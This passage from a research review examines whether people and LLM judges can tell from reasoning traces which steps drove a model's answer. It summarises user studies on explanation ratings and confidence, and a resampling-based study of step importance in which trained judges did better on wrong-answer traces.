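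How much this limit matters depends on what raters are asked. "I could follow each step" is a statement about the reader and the text. Palod and colleagues asked whether the reasoning had helped people understand how the model reached its answer, which is partly a question about the model. A reader may answer yes only because the account was convincing.

In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), 32 undergraduates saw explanations of how a model classified movie reviews or people's incomes. The explanations were aids such as lists of influential words, not reasoning traces. Students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a classification, then predicted how the model would classify an altered input. The study found no evidence that the ratings predicted success, but it couldn't rule out a modest relationship. For movie reviews, the 95% interval for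 the difference in prediction accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 ran from a 2.9 percentage point decrease to a 5.2 point increase.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used text closer to a trace. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they could also see the model's step-by-step reasoning or a later justification, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the added confidence may have come from practice, because the explanations appeared in the second phase. Still, confidence rose much more than accuracy, so readers' sense that they understand a model is weak evidence that they can predict it.

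### Whether the text shows which steps matter

Readers may fail to identify the important steps because they read badly or because the text doesn't reveal them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text reveals them, using language models as readers. To measure each step's importance, they had the original model finish the trace 50 times from each point between steps, and calculated how much the step changed the share of attempts that reached the original answer.

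In one geometry trace, two steps were similar remarks about a possible mistake. One had no effect, while the other led the model to a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. In the traces of the main model tested, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points.

LLM judges then tried to tell from the text which steps the model had used. On Du and colleagues' measure, guessing scores about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score about 0.6, not 1, because the estimates of each step's importance are noisy. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on the main set of problems. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with right answers.

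No people took part or rated how legible the traces were, so the experiment does not fully support the title. The results suggest that people would also struggle with correct traces, because even models trained on thousands of labeled steps found few usable clues in them. Larger trained models did little better than small ones, which also suggests that the text is the problem. But the largest judge had only 32 billion parameters, and people may notice things that these models missed.

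"Important" can also mean different things. If a model would reach the right answer from any point in its trace, every step has zero importance on this measure, even the steps the argument needs. A reader who picks one of those steps has understood the argument. When Lim and colleagues asked students which step led most directly to the answer, the students agreed little. Neither deletion nor repeated sampling could establish which students were right, because both measure something else.

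The better results on wrong answers are encouraging for readers who want to find where a trace went wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest in those traces, 55% to 60% were important, which is close to the ceiling. Some of these steps may have been easy to identify, however, because in many wrong traces the important step was the one that stated the final answer.
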